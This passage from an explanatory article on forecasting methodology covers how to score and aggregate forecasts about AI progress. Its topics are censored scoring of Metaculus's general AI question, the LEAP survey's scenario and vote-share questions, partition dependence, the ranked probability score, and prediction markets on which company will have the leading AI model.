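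Scoring only the resolved questions can also make forecasters look better than they are. Suppose instead that the events had a constant chance of happening each year, with a median wait of ten years. The forecasts' density would then be highest at the start, and the resolved questions would have an average log score of about −2.9, compared with −3.7 for the full set.

This may distort Metaculus's record on AI. In an analysis on the Effective Altruism Forum, Metaculus scored its forecasts on 88 resolved numeric and date questions about AI. After rescaling every range to a length of 1, it found an average CRPS of 0.096 for the Community Prediction and 0.172 for a forecast spread evenly over each range. Metaculus named the general AI question as an example of its most meaningful ones, but the average excludes it because it hadn't resolved. The size of the distortion is unclear because the analysis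 pools date questions with numeric ones, and most numeric questions resolve on schedule. Rescaling also makes the same error count for less on a longer range. A single-date forecast five years off scores 0.028 on a 180-year range and 0.083 on a 60-year range.

The organiser can fix this by choosing an evaluation date and scoring the questions still open on that date as censored. In the invented example, each of the 70 open questions would score ln(0.70) = −0.36, and the organiser could see that 30 events had happened, as the forecasts implied.

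The same method can provisionally score forecasts on the general AI question. The February 2025 forecast gave a 25% chance of general AI by October 10, 2026, which implied roughly 26% by early December. If no existing system turns out to qualify, its score so far is ln(0.74) = −0.30. A forecast of 60% by early December would have scored −0.92, and a forecast of 5% would have scored −0.05.

The "if" is needed because Metaculus resolves a date question to the day the conditions were met, even if it only determines this much later. Metaculus' *When will the first weakly general AI system be devised* (2020) has a definition that is easier to meet. In October 2026, the 25% quantile of its combined forecast was September 23, 2026, which had already passed. Some forecasters may have thought that an existing system would qualify once somebody ran the tests, and others had probably not updated their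 forecasts for a long time.

As time passes, a steady median can also reflect a change in forecasters' expectations. The general AI median was April 4, 2030 in February 2025 and April 15, 2030 in December 2026. If forecasters had learned nothing in those 22 months except that general AI hadn't arrived, they should have removed the first 26% of the distribution and rescaled the rest, which would have moved the median to about 2033. The median was 2033 in February 2026, according to 80,000 Hours' *Shrinking AGI timelines*. Its return to 2030 therefore means that forecasters now expect faster progress than they did in early 2025.

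### Choosing the last date

A distant last date distinguishes AGI in 2090 from AGI never arriving, but it also weakens the incentive to report "never" honestly. Hardly anyone forecasting today will be alive to be scored in 2199, so in practice the question will either resolve with a date or not be scored. A forecaster with 20% on "never" can spread it over the earlier dates instead, which raises the density there by a quarter and the baseline score by 100 × ln(1.25) / 2, or 11 points, if AGI comes. Metaculus warns of similar bad incentives in yes-or-no questions that have no clear way to resolve No. With a last date of 2080, some of today's forecasters could still lose points for leaving out "never".

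The last date affects scores in two other ways. On a linear axis, ending the range in 2080 instead of 2199 makes the range about a third as long and lowers everyone's baseline score by about 55 points for the same belief and outcome, while peer scores hardly change. An earlier scheduled close also lets forecasters keep more of their score if the question resolves early, because Metaculus counts zeros from the resolution until the scheduled close. If general AI arrived in April 2030, forecasters who had taken part since August 2020 would keep about 5% of their score with a close in 2199 and 16% with a close in 2080.

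The range also determines how precisely forecasters can answer. Each of Metaculus's 200 cells covers nearly 11 months on a linear axis from 2020 to 2199. If the axis ends in 2080, each cell covers about 3.6 months, which is still coarse for someone who expects AGI next year.

A bigger problem is that each Metaculus slider sets the position and width of a bell-shaped curve that is symmetric along the axis, while beliefs about AGI are lopsided in calendar time. In October 2026, the lower quartile was 2.6 years before the median and the upper quartile was 5.9 years after it. A single curve on a linear axis with the same median and the same distance between quartiles would put 26% of its probability in the past and almost none after 2080.

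A logarithmic axis that measures the wait from October 2026 suits this forecast much better. The quartiles are waits of about 1.4, 4.1 and 10 years, each roughly two and a half times the one before. A single curve fitted to them puts no probability in the past, about 5% after 2080 and 1.4% after 2199. These numbers are reasonable, but they come from the shape of the curve and don't reflect a considered view about "never". A forecaster who believes there is a 15% chance that AGI will never come should add a second curve with a weight of 15% and place it beyond the right-hand end of the axis.

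Logarithmic time is most useful when plausible waits range from months to decades, because a few months then matter for an early arrival but not for a late one. It is less necessary for LEAP's conditional forecast, whose quartiles are 11 and 15 years from the median, close enough to symmetric for an ordinary calendar axis.

A logarithmic time axis also goes out of date. On the weakly general AI question, Metaculus's axis labels run from 2020 to 2200, and nine of the 18 are for 2024 or earlier. If the labels are evenly spaced, about half the axis now covers past dates, and the finest cells are in 2020, when the question opened. An organiser who wants to keep such a question running for decades needs to reset the start of the axis periodically or open a new question.

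Another option is to ask what forecasters will expect on a fixed date. Metaculus' *As of July 1, 2022, when will top forecasters expect the first AGI to be developed* (2020) resolved on schedule, as June 2030. The 81 forecasters' combined forecast had a median of May 2035 and a 25% quantile of May 2031, so top forecasters came to expect AGI earlier than most of the 81 had predicted. The combined forecast still earned a baseline score of +26. The question could be scored without waiting for AGI, but the score measures only how well people predicted other forecasters' opinions.

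## Ordered options: slow, moderate or rapid AI progress by 2030

In LEAP's first survey, in the summer of 2025, respondents also predicted other people's opinions. They were given slow, moderate and rapid scenarios for AI progress by the end of 2030, and predicted what percentage of LEAP's panelists would, at that time, pick each one as the best match for what had happened. The three percentages had to add up to 100%, as in a multiple-choice question, but these options have an order, with moderate between slow and rapid.

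The table gives a few of the examples that Murphy and colleagues used to define the scenarios.

| | Slow | Moderate | Rapid |
|---|---|---|---|
| Freelance programming | AI can do about half of the jobs that take an experienced person 8 hours | AI can do almost all jobs of up to 5 days | No human freelancer outperforms AI |
| Research | Good literature reviews, but rarely new solutions to hard problems | Fast improvements in areas such as solar cells, with human assistants | Years of research in days, weeks or months |
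| Writing | Respectable short stories | Novels that a publisher would accept | Novels that could win a Pulitzer Prize |
| Household robots | Load a dishwasher in some homes, more slowly than people | Load one in any US home, as fast as most people | Do the dishes and fix the plumbing in any home in the world |

A capability counts if some AI system has it, whether or not anyone uses it. The system must be about as reliable as a professional and cost no more than that professional's salary. In December 2030, the Forecasting Research Institute will ask the panel to vote, and the vote shares will be the answer.

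The average expert predicted 28% for slow and 23% for rapid, which leaves 49% for moderate. The paper's first version described the 23% as the chance of a world that most resembles the rapid scenario. Critics on the Effective Altruism Forum objected to the three options and to that description.

### The missing option below "slow"

Bouchard argued that the slow scenario already assumes a lot of progress. Someone who expected AI to stall in 2025 had no option that matched that view, and calling such capable systems "slow" might make the faster scenarios seem more ordinary. Bouchard noted that even Metaculus's forecasters, who tend to expect fast progress, gave a median date of mid-2032 for a reliable general household robot. The Metaculus question has extra conditions, so the comparison is inexact.

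Murphy replied that the words "best matching" account for outcomes outside the three scenarios, since slow is the closest match if AI stalls and rapid is the closest if AI goes far beyond the rapid scenario. Murphy also defended the short list, saying that the team had tested versions with a section on current capabilities, but that longer surveys burden respondents and can make their answers worse. Murphy accepted that the paper should have mentioned "best matching" when it gave the results.

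The three options therefore cover every outcome. But the 28% for slow doesn't separate people who expect stagnation from people who expect what the scenario describes. Readers also interpret the descriptions differently. Bouchard put the chance of AI reaching the slow scenario's capabilities by the end of 2030 at well under 0.1%, while Murphy reported that some people thought AI had already reached them in 2025.

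The scenarios are also points on a scale with no stated boundaries between them. If AI can do nearly all two-day programming jobs in 2030 but not five-day ones, each panelist will have to decide whether that is closer to slow or to moderate. Progress may also be uneven across fields. The Millennium Prize proofs of 2026 already go beyond the slow scenario's description of research, at least in mathematics, but they aren't evidence that robots can load dishwashers. Two panelists who agree on every fact could vote differently because one gives more weight to research and the other to robots.

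A question about a single measurable quantity avoids these problems. For example, a question writer could ask for the longest programming job that AI can reliably finish by the end of 2030, measured by how long it takes a person:

- Under 8 hours
- 8 hours to under 40 hours
- 40 hours to under 200 hours
- 200 hours or more

Every possible result, including exactly 8 hours, falls into only one band. The first band covers stagnation and the last has no upper limit. Each boundary is five times the previous one, which suits a quantity that grows multiplicatively. But the question covers only programming, while LEAP's aim was to forecast AI progress as a whole.

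### A vote share is not a probability

The second criticism concerned what the 23% means. The pseudonymous forum writer titotal, in *Explaining a subtle but important error in the LEAP survey*, distinguishes three questions:

- What is the probability that progress will be rapid?
- What is the probability that "rapid" will be the panel's most common choice?
- What percentage of the panel will choose "rapid"?

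LEAP asked what percentage of the panel would choose each option. A footnote in the paper described this as a question about the probability of the panel's choice, but the main text reported the answers as probabilities of rapid progress itself.

The three can be very different. Here are three invented forecasters who all expect a 23% vote share for rapid, on average:

| Forecaster's belief | Expected vote share for rapid | Probability that rapid gets the most votes |
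|---|---|---|
| 23% chance that everyone picks rapid, 77% chance that nobody does | 23% | 23% |
| Certain that 23% will pick rapid and most of the rest moderate | 23% | 0% |
| 40% chance that half the panel picks rapid and the rest split evenly, 60% chance that 5% pick it | 23% | 40% |

According to titotal, LEAP scores these answers by squared error, so 23% is the best answer for all three forecasters. If it used absolute error, the best answer would be the median share, which is 0% for the first, 23% for the second and 5% for the third. Few respondents are likely to have worked this out during a long survey. At least one superforecaster, David Mathers, said afterwards that he had misread the question.

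Even the probability that rapid wins the vote can differ from the probability of rapid progress. In titotal's example, a forecaster believes that there is a 23% chance of rapid progress. The forecaster also thinks that the panel would choose "rapid" with 90% probability if progress were rapid and with 20% probability if it weren't. The probability that the panel chooses "rapid" is then

0.23 × 0.90 + 0.77 × 0.20 = 36%

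The question asks about a vote because nobody can measure "rapid progress" directly, and without an agreed answer forecasts couldn't be scored. Researchers call measures that rely on other people's judgments "intersubjective", and Atanasov and Himmelstein (2023) include them among the ways to identify skilled forecasters when questions take years to resolve. Ezra Karger, who co-wrote the paper that uses this question, added that a vote separates an expert's own bias from the forecast. An expert who will call any outcome "rapid" can still predict what the others will say.

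As titotal replied, one number can't distinguish between the two beliefs. A forecaster who predicts 50% may think rapid progress is as likely as not, or that the panel will vote at random whatever happens. Karger also objected that the error hardly affects the paper's main findings, and titotal agreed that the criticism applies to only one of 18 questions.

The authors corrected the paper, which now states that the average expert thinks 23% of LEAP panelists will choose the rapid scenario. For future surveys, titotal suggests first asking for each person's own probabilities, without scoring them. The survey could then ask two questions that can be scored, namely how likely each scenario is to win the vote and what share of the panel would agree if that scenario came true.

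*Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI* (Karger, Kuusela and colleagues, 2026) later used the middle version, asking economists, AI professionals and others for the probability that each scenario would be an expert panel's most common choice. It too summarises the answers as probabilities of the scenarios themselves, and reports that the average economist gave 61.4% to moderate or rapid progress.

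LEAP's panel took a shortened version of that survey in February 2026. The median expert gave about 24% to slow, 50% to moderate and 20% to rapid, close to the average vote shares predicted in 2025. One explanation is that many people treat both questions as "how likely is this scenario?". Another is that respondents to the full survey saw the preliminary 2025 averages, roughly 30%, 48% and 22%, and some may have started from those.

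### How the number of options changes the answers

The list of options can affect a forecast even when everyone understands the question. *Subjective Probability Assessment in Decision Analysis* (Fox and Clemen, 2005) reports five studies of how people judge probabilities when researchers divide the same possibilities in different ways. People's answers leaned towards equal probabilities for the listed options. Psychologists call this partition dependence.

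Fox and Clemen found the effect both with separate events and with ranges of a continuous quantity. They suggest that people start by giving every option the same probability and then adjust too little for what they know. People who knew more about the subject showed less of the bias, but even leading experts in decision analysis showed some.

A simple formula shows what this could do to LEAP's question. Suppose people's answers are a weighted average of equal probabilities and their real beliefs:

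answer = w × (1 / number of options) + (1 − w) × belief

With w = 0.3 and three options, real beliefs of about 26% for slow, 56% for moderate and 19% for rapid would produce the reported 28%, 49% and 23%. The weight of 0.3 is only an assumption. Now suppose LEAP had split one of the scenarios in two, and add the two halves' probabilities back together:

| Options offered | Slow, total | Moderate | Rapid, total |
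|---|---|---|---|
| Slow, moderate, rapid | 28% | 49% | 23% |
| Slow, moderate, rapid, very rapid | 25.5% | 46.5% | 28% |
| Stagnation, slow, moderate, rapid | 33% | 46.5% | 20.5% |

Everyone's beliefs are the same in every row, but splitting the rapid option makes rapid progress look more likely than slow progress, and adding the option Bouchard wanted makes slow progress look much more likely than rapid progress. A question writer who adds an option to make the list fairer may therefore also change the forecast.

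Nobody can tell from LEAP's published averages how strong the effect was. Benjamin Tereick, who had recommended a grant to the institute, argued that the 28% average for the slow scenario gives little sign that respondents found it wildly ambitious. Bouchard answered that nobody can detect a wording effect from one version of a question, just as nobody could have guessed the 69-year gap between "tasks" and "occupations" from the AI Impacts question on tasks alone. Bouchard is right about this. To measure the effect, LEAP could give randomly chosen halves of the panel different lists and compare the totals. Murphy said that LEAP was running tests of question framing and would publish the results.

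### From windshield wipers to the rise of humans

The same LEAP survey had another question with ordered options, and it covered a much wider range. Its scale comes from the writer Nate Silver's book *On the Edge*, which ranks technologies by their impact on society. Silver calls it the technological Richter scale because, like the scale for earthquakes, it is roughly logarithmic. Respondents gave the probability that AI's net impact by the end of 2040 would be at each of six levels:

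- Level 5: technology of the month, such as a leading brand of windshield wipers
- Level 6: technology of the year, such as the VCR
- Level 7: technology of the decade, such as credit cards or social media
- Level 8: technology of the century, such as electricity or cars
- Level 9: technology of the millennium, such as agriculture or the wheel
- Level 10: an event that changes the fate of the planet, such as the rise of humans

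Sceptics can assign their probability to the low levels, and Murphy cited this question when defending the narrower one about scenarios. This question also asks directly for probabilities, which avoids the confusion over vote shares. But LEAP gave up on scoring it. Murphy and colleagues told respondents that the question would never resolve because it is "inherently subjective", and offered ten $200 prizes for the best written reasons.

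LEAP repeated the question in spring 2026. The table gives the average probabilities, with the 2026 figures from the Forecasting Research Institute.

| Level | Experts, 2025 | Experts, 2026 | Superforecasters, 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 or lower | 37% | 30% | 34.5% |
| 8 | 31% | 35% | 34% |
| 9 or 10 | 32% | 35% | 31.5% |

In 2025, the public gave 22% to the top two levels, ten points less than the experts did.

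Partition dependence could matter here too, but the experts were clearly not just spreading their probabilities evenly across the six levels. An even spread would put 33% on the top two levels and 33% on the bottom two. In 2025, the experts gave the top two almost exactly that, but gave the bottom two only 15%.

Because the levels have numbers, an organiser can summarise each forecast by its average level. Among people who answered both times, the experts' average rose from 7.86 to 8.06 and the superforecasters' from 7.50 to 7.89. The public's barely moved, from 7.18 to 7.25. If each level meant ten times the impact of the one below, as with the size of an earthquake's waves, the experts' rise of 0.20 would mean about 60% more impact. Silver's scale isn't precise enough to support that figure, but the calculation shows that a small change in level may not be a small change in impact.

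The shift looks larger when measured by the level each person considers most likely. The share of experts whose top choice was level 8 grew from 38% to 53%, and superforecasters' most common top choice moved from level 7 to level 8. These figures can exaggerate a change of mind, because someone who goes from 34% on level 7 and 33% on level 8 to the reverse has a new top choice but almost the same forecast. For ordered options, the average level or the full set of probabilities is a more reliable measure of how much opinion has moved.

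### Giving credit for near misses

Suppose the scenario question had a single correct answer, the one that wins the panel's vote. Two invented forecasters both give rapid a 30% chance:

| Forecaster | Slow | Moderate | Rapid |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 10% | 60% | 30% |
| B | 60% | 10% | 30% |

If progress turns out to be rapid, both forecasters get a log score of ln(0.30) = −1.20, which is about −10 on Metaculus's baseline score for a three-option question. A put most of the remaining probability on moderate, the neighbouring option, while B put most of it on slow, at the other end of the scale. Neither the log score nor a Brier score summed over the three options, which is 0.86 for both forecasters, reflects this difference.

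The ranked probability score, or RPS, takes the order into account. It is the version of the CRPS for a list of options, and it also works with cumulative probabilities. Write F₁ for the probability a forecaster gives to slow, and F₂ for the combined probability of slow and moderate. H₁ and H₂ are the matching values for the actual outcome, so H₁ is 1 if slow wins and 0 otherwise, and H₂ is 1 if slow or moderate wins. Then

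RPS = (F₁ − H₁)² + (F₂ − H₂)²

Lower scores are better. The first term is the Brier score on the binary question "Will progress be slow?", and the second is the Brier score on "Will progress be moderate or slower?". Both terms are proper, so their sum is proper too. With more options, the formula has one term for each boundary between neighbouring options.

If rapid wins, H₁ and H₂ are both 0. Forecaster A gets 0.10² + 0.70² = 0.50, and forecaster B gets 0.60² + 0.70² = 0.85. The full results are:

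| Winning scenario | Log score, A | Log score, B | RPS, A | RPS, B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Slow | −2.30 | −0.51 | 0.90 | 0.25 |
| Moderate | −0.51 | −2.30 | 0.10 | 0.45 |
| Rapid | −1.20 | −1.20 | 0.50 | 0.85 |

The RPS can even give a better score to a forecaster who put less probability on the correct answer. Someone who put 75% on moderate and 25% on rapid would score 0.56 if rapid won, better than B's 0.85, although B gave rapid 30%. B would get the better log score. Which ranking is right depends on what the forecast is for. A government that had prepared for moderate progress would be better placed for rapid progress than one that had prepared for slow progress, so the RPS fits its needs. If the three scenarios called for completely different plans, a near miss would be no more useful than a distant one, and the log score would be the better choice.

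The RPS has its own weakness, because it treats every step between neighbouring options as equally large. On Silver's scale, it would penalise confusing a brand of windshield wipers with the VCR as much as confusing the Industrial Revolution with the rise of humans. Adding options also changes the scores. If an organiser split "rapid" in two, a forecaster who was wrong about the new boundary would receive an extra penalty. Organisers should therefore space the options so that each step matters about equally, and shouldn't compare raw scores from questions with different lists of options.

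The formula also works for LEAP's actual question, which will resolve to three vote shares. H₁ is then the share of panelists who choose slow, and H₂ the share who choose slow or moderate. If votes went to rapid, a forecaster who had predicted they would go to moderate would score better than one who had predicted slow.

### Medians that don't add up to 100%

When an organiser combines these forecasts, the probabilities must still total 100%. Averages do so automatically, which is why Murphy and colleagues report averages instead of medians on the scenario and technology questions.

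The median forecasts for each option may not add up to 100%. The 38 superforecasters in the survey by Karger and colleagues gave medians of 40.5%, 46% and 10%, which add up to 96.5%. Dividing each median by 0.965 brings the total to 100%, and Metaculus rescales medians the same way for multiple-choice questions.

| Superforecasters | Slow | Moderate | Rapid |
|---|---|---|---|
| Median of each option | 40.5% | 46% | 10% |
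| Medians rescaled to 100% | 42% | 47.7% | 10.4% |
| Average | 45% | 42.4% | 12.6% |

The superforecasters' average probabilities make slow progress the most likely result, but their rescaled medians favour moderate progress. The results differ because a quarter of the superforecasters gave slow progress a probability of 66% or more. Those high answers pull the average up, but the median would be the same if that quarter had all said 100%.

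Careless answers also distort averages more than medians. In a group of ten, one person who misreads the question and puts 100% on rapid can raise the average for rapid by up to ten percentage points. The problem with rescaling medians is that it changes every number by the same factor, even when the total falls short of 100% because people disagree about only one or two options.

Ordered options allow another method that needs no rescaling. The organiser takes the median of the cumulative probabilities, first for slow and then for slow and moderate together, and works back to the three options. The second median can't be lower than the first, because nobody's second number is lower than their first. The result is therefore always a valid forecast. Here are the three methods for the three people from the earlier example of rescaling, who answered 70/20/10, 20/70/10 and 10/20/70:

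| Method | Slow | Moderate | Rapid |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average | 33% | 37% | 30% |
| Rescaled medians | 40% | 40% | 20% |
| Median of cumulative probabilities | 20% | 70% | 10% |

The cumulative probabilities for slow are 70%, 20% and 10%, with a median of 20%. For slow and moderate together they are 90%, 90% and 30%, with a median of 90%. That leaves 70% for moderate and 10% for rapid. Moderate gets the highest probability under this method because one person leans towards slow and another towards rapid, which puts the median between them. Averaging the same answers gives a nearly even three-way split. When the people at the two ends have good reasons for their views, the average shows more accurately how much the group disagrees.

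## Unordered options: which company will have the best AI model?

Companies have no natural order, so a forecaster who picks OpenAI when Google wins is as wrong as one who picks Meta. The ranked probability score is therefore not useful here, because it gives credit for near misses, such as expecting moderate progress when progress is rapid. The ordinary log and Brier scores apply instead.

Prediction markets regularly run questions on which company will have the best AI model on a set date. Most use LMArena's text leaderboard, formerly called Chatbot Arena, to decide the answer. Its users compare answers from two anonymous models and vote for the better one, and a statistical method called the Bradley-Terry model turns the votes into scores. Epoch AI's *Text Arena (Coding)* explains this process for one part of the leaderboard.

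### The race at the end of 2025

On the prediction market Polymarket, each company has its own contract. A Yes share pays $1 if the company wins and nothing otherwise, so a price of 79 cents is roughly a 79% forecast. A No share pays $1 if the company doesn't win.

For December 31, 2025, PolymarketScan's *Which company has best AI model end of 2025?* lists nine contracts: Alibaba, Anthropic, DeepSeek, Google, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI, Tencent and xAI. It has no "Other" contract. Struct's *Which company has best AI model end of 2025* gives the rule for Google's contract, which would resolve Yes if "any model owned by Google" had the highest score at noon Eastern time. Google won, according to the market archive Polyguana.

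Trading volume was a poor guide to which company would win. Of the $31 million traded, $8.7 million was in Microsoft's contract, twice as much as in Google's, although Microsoft's last listed price was 0.1 cents.

Good Judgment Open, a public forecasting site, asked almost the same thing as a single multiple-choice question, *Which organization's large language model (LLM) will be ranked first*. That question also resolved as Google, on November 14, 2025. OpenAI had ranked first in December 2024.

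The table compares forecasts for several deadlines. In order, the forecasts come from Mousterou (2025), PolymarketScan, Polymarket's *Which company has the best AI model end of March?* (2025) and Good Judgment Open's 2026 edition.

| Forecast made | Deadline | Google | OpenAI | Anthropic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| January 3, 2025 | January 31, 2025 | 83% | 13% | 2% |
| Last listed price | December 31, 2025 | 99.9% | 0.1% | 0.1% |
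| January 2026 | March 31, 2026 | 79% | 5.5% | 3.6% |
| January 2026 | November 13, 2026 | 41% | 20% | 13% |

The last two rows come from different crowds and have different deadlines, and a later deadline gives rivals more time to release something better. The November forecast was also changing quickly, with Google down 12 points in a month and Anthropic up five.

### Exactly one winner

A list of options is mutually exclusive if no two can both be right, and exhaustive if at least one must be. Companies can tie, so the options for "Which company will lead?" may not be mutually exclusive. Rules for ties differ widely, even among questions about the same leaderboard. The exchange Kalshi has one kind of contract on which model leads on a set date (Kalshi's *TOPMODEL*) and another on whether an organisation reaches first place on any day before a date (Kalshi's *TOPAI*). Polymarket had a version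 of the second for 2025, and its rules appear in Accrue's *Which companies will have a #1 AI model this year?*.

| Question | If Google's and OpenAI's best models tie exactly |
|---|---|
| Polymarket, best model at the end of 2025 | Google wins, because it comes first in the alphabet |
| Good Judgment Open, first on November 14, 2025 | The company whose model has more votes wins |
| Kalshi, top model on a set date | The model with more votes wins, then the one released earlier |
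| Polymarket, companies with a #1 model in 2025 | Both count as first |
| Kalshi, organisations reaching #1 before a set date | Neither counts as first |

The alphabetical rule is arbitrary but unambiguous. A later Polymarket question, in Struct's *Will Claude Opus 4.7 Thinking have the best AI model*, uses unrounded scores before alphabetical order, so an exact tie is very unlikely.

A joint release is harder to resolve. If Microsoft and OpenAI had jointly built and owned the top model, both companies' contracts could arguably have resolved Yes under the "owned by" rule. A merger causes a similar problem. If Meta had bought xAI on December 20 and an xAI model had led on December 31, Meta would have owned the winner, but the leaderboard might still have listed it under xAI. The question writer can avoid both disputes by using the organisation name that the leaderboard shows at the deadline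 and saying which name counts if it shows two. Kalshi's first contract avoids them by listing models instead of companies, and it treats a renamed model as the same model. But new models appear much more often than new companies, so a list of models goes out of date sooner.

These problems do occur. *Unravelling the Probabilistic Forest* (Saguillo, Ghafouri and colleagues, 2025) mentions a market on the 2024 World Blitz Chess Championship that could pay out on only one champion, but the event ended with two. ChainSecurity's *Polymarket NegRiskAdapter Audit* notes that several contracts in a set could resolve Yes, or all of them No, so Polymarket keeps an emergency procedure that lets authorised accounts settle such cases.

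### A newcomer halfway through

The nine-company list was not exhaustive. If the French company Mistral had led on December 31, all nine contracts would have resolved No. The previous month's market, Accrue's *Which company has best AI model end of November*, had 15 contracts, including one for Mistral.

An "Other" option covers companies that the question doesn't list, and it can be the correct answer. Good Judgment Open's *What organization's AI model will perform best in the 2025 ARC Prize* offered six companies and "Another organization". The final crowd forecast gave OpenAI 29%, "Another organization" 28% and Google 17%, and the question resolved as "Another organization". The 28% was a respectable forecast, but it doesn't show which organisations forecasters had in mind.

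Giving a newcomer its own option partway through would provide that detail, but it changes what the earlier forecasts mean. Suppose a forecaster gave Google 50%, OpenAI 30% and "Other" 20%, with 15 of those 20 points meant for a start-up. The organiser then gives the start-up its own option, and the forecaster doesn't update. If the old percentages are kept, the start-up has 0%, which Metaculus would raise to its minimum of 0.1%. If the start-up then wins, the log score for the rest of the question is −6.9, instead of the ln(0.20) = −1.6 it would have been had the start-up stayed in "Other", even though the forecaster had allowed for the start-up.

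The organiser can prevent this by counting the start-up as part of "Other" when scoring earlier forecasts, and by asking everyone for a new forecast. If the original list had no "Other", the earlier forecasts can't be salvaged, because forecasters had to divide 100% among companies that didn't include the winner.

Metaculus's writing guidelines have no separate rule for adding options, so the general advice against changing an open question applies. If a question does change, Metaculus usually notes the change in the question text and the comments.

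According to Polymarket's *Negative Risk Markets*, some markets start with named options, an "Other" option and several hidden placeholders for newcomers. When a newcomer emerges, Polymarket assigns it a placeholder, and "Other" no longer includes it. In the example above, somebody who had paid 20 cents for a share of "Other" would then hold something worth about 5 cents, although nobody's opinion of the start-up had changed. Polymarket therefore advises traders to avoid "Other", which makes the price of "Other" a poor forecast. The Claude Opus market, by contrast, allowed no new options, so the meaning of "Other" never changed.

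### When prices don't add up to 100%

As long as exactly one option will win, Polymarket traders have a financial reason to push the nine prices toward a total of 100%, though nobody has to make them add up.

Suppose a market has only three possible winners, and Yes shares cost 60, 25 and 10 cents. A trader who buys one of each pays 95 cents and will certainly collect $1, a profit of 5 cents. Such purchases raise the prices until the profit is gone.

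If the prices are 60, 30 and 15 cents, the total is 105 cents and the trader buys one No share in each company instead. These cost 40, 70 and 85 cents, or $1.95 together. Two of the three must pay out, so the trader collects $2.

The first trade is safe only if the list is exhaustive, because every Yes share becomes worthless if an unlisted company wins. The second is safe only if the options are mutually exclusive, because only one No share would pay out if two companies won.

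Trading costs allow some error to remain. If each share costs an extra δ to trade, the inequalities in *Semantic Non-Fungibility and Violations of the Law of One Price* (2026) mean that for n options the Yes prices can add up to anything between

1 − nδ and 1 + nδ

without leaving a profitable trade. With a cost of half a cent per share, that is 98.5% to 101.5% for three companies, but 92.5% to 107.5% for 15.

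The smallest price step also affects what the prices add up to. The last listed prices in the 2025 market were 99.9% for Google and 0.1% for each of the other eight companies, a total of 100.7%. Buying one No share on each of the nine at those prices would have cost $7.993 and paid $8, a return of less than 0.1%. On Kalshi's contract, where prices move in steps of one cent, eight companies with almost no chance would add up to 8% at the lowest price.

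Traders also have to wait for their money. If a set of Yes shares costs 98 cents six months before the deadline, the certain profit is about 4% a year. Anyone who can earn that in a savings account has no reason to correct the price.

Polymarket removes the wait when prices total more than 100%, because traders can convert a No share in one company into a Yes share in every other. If Yes shares in three companies trade at 60, 30 and 15 cents, a trader can buy No on the first for 40 cents, convert it, and sell the two resulting Yes shares for 45 cents, making an immediate profit of 5 cents. No such conversion exists for totals below 100%. Kalshi instead releases the part of a trader's deposit that offsetting positions have made unnecessary.

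Gebele, Mutzel and Matthes (2026), in *Executable Arbitrage and Market Efficiency in Prediction Markets*, searched Polymarket order books from April and May 2026 for gaps that would have been profitable after fees. They found 2,098 in the direction without a conversion and only 36 in the other. In Polymarket's earlier system, which had no conversion, the two directions were about equally common. The two samples cover different periods and trading systems, so the comparison isn't a clean experiment, but the result is what one would expect if waiting for money keeps gaps open. Of the 624 gaps whose length they examined, 366 lasted at least 50 minutes, and most of the others closed within seconds.

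It is unclear how much traders earn this way. For markets that resolved between April 2024 and April 2025, Saguillo and colleagues found gaps in 662 of 1,578 multi-option markets and estimated that traders made about $29 million from them. Gebele and colleagues estimated about $290,000 for the same year, because they counted only conversions and complete sets bought within ten minutes. Saguillo and colleagues included sets bought over about an hour and sets that left out unlikely options, so some of their $29 million may be winnings from ordinary bets.

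### Totals that should exceed 100%

Probabilities in a list need not add up to 100% when more than one option can come true. In Polymarket's *Which companies will have a #1 AI model by December 31?*, which covers 2026, Google stood at 77%, OpenAI at 42%, xAI at 21% and eleven other companies at 7% to 15% each, for a total of 251%. Several companies can each lead at some point in the year, so this total means that about 2.5 of the listed companies are expected to do so.

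That figure is probably too high. Traders had put only $14,147 into the market, and nobody had traded Alibaba's contract, which still showed 9%. Because the contracts aren't mutually exclusive, traders can't correct a total that is too high by trading across the set. Someone has to correct each price separately, and has to think a contract at 9% is worth betting against.

### Does forcing the total help?

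Metaculus used question groups for lists of candidates before it introduced multiple choice. Even when only one candidate can win, the medians in a group may add up to more or less than 100%, and Metaculus has no traders to correct the total. In a multiple-choice question, forecasters can't submit until their numbers total 100%. An "Auto-sum" button scales the numbers in proportion, so if they total 98.5%, it spreads the missing 1.5 points across the options.

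When Metaculus launched multiple-choice questions, it said that making the probabilities sum to 100% would make forecasts more accurate. Whether it does depends on how the probabilities are corrected. For example, a forecast of 60%, 40% and 20% for three rival companies adds up to 120%, and scaling it to 100% gives 50%, 33% and 17%. The table shows Brier scores summed over the three options, so lower is better.

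| Winner | Original, total 120% | Scaled in proportion | 6.7 points off each |
|---|---|---|---|
| First company | 0.36 | 0.39 | 0.35 |
| Second company | 0.76 | 0.72 | 0.75 |
| Third company | 1.16 | 1.06 | 1.15 |

When the probabilities add up to more than 100%, subtracting the same number of percentage points from each option improves the score slightly whichever company wins. Scaling them down proportionally improves the score more if an outsider wins but worsens it if the favourite wins. Requiring a total of 100% probably helps most before any scaling, when a forecaster sees a total of 120% and has to decide which company's probability is too high.

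### How the number of options changes the score

On Metaculus, a forecaster who gives 50% to the winner gets a baseline score of 0 if there are two options and about 67 if there are eight. An even spread gives each of eight options only 12.5%, a quarter as much. For N options, the formula simplifies to

100 × (1 + ln p / ln N)

| Options | 50% on the winner | 10% on the winner |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0 | −232 |
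| 4 | +50 | −66 |
| 8 | +67 | −11 |
| 15 | +74 | +15 |

With 15 options, a forecaster who gave the winner only 10% still gets a positive baseline score. A question writer can therefore raise everyone's baseline score, but not their peer scores, by adding companies that nobody expects to win. A forecast of 79% for Google would have earned a baseline score of +66 on "Google or another company?" and +89 on a list of nine options.

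Splitting the list into one binary question per company inflates scores even more. A forecaster who knows nothing about eight companies and gives each a 12.5% chance scores 0 on the multiple-choice question. On eight binary questions, the same forecaster scores +81 for each of the seven losers and −200 for the winner, an average of +46. Most of that average comes from knowing that only one company can win.

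### One question or several

A single multiple-choice question suits a contest with one winner on one day and a list of options that is unlikely to change. Readers get a complete forecast, and each forecaster gets one score instead of eight or nine scores that all depend on the same event. The list should be short, partly because long lists pull people towards equal probabilities, as they can with ordered scenarios.

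Separate binary questions work better when several companies can succeed, as in "Who will reach first place during 2027?". They also suit forecasters who know one company well, because Metaculus doesn't require anyone to answer every question in a group. If a new company appears in June, the organiser can open a question about it without changing what any earlier forecast meant.

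## Comparing forecasters across formats: AI systems against professional forecasters

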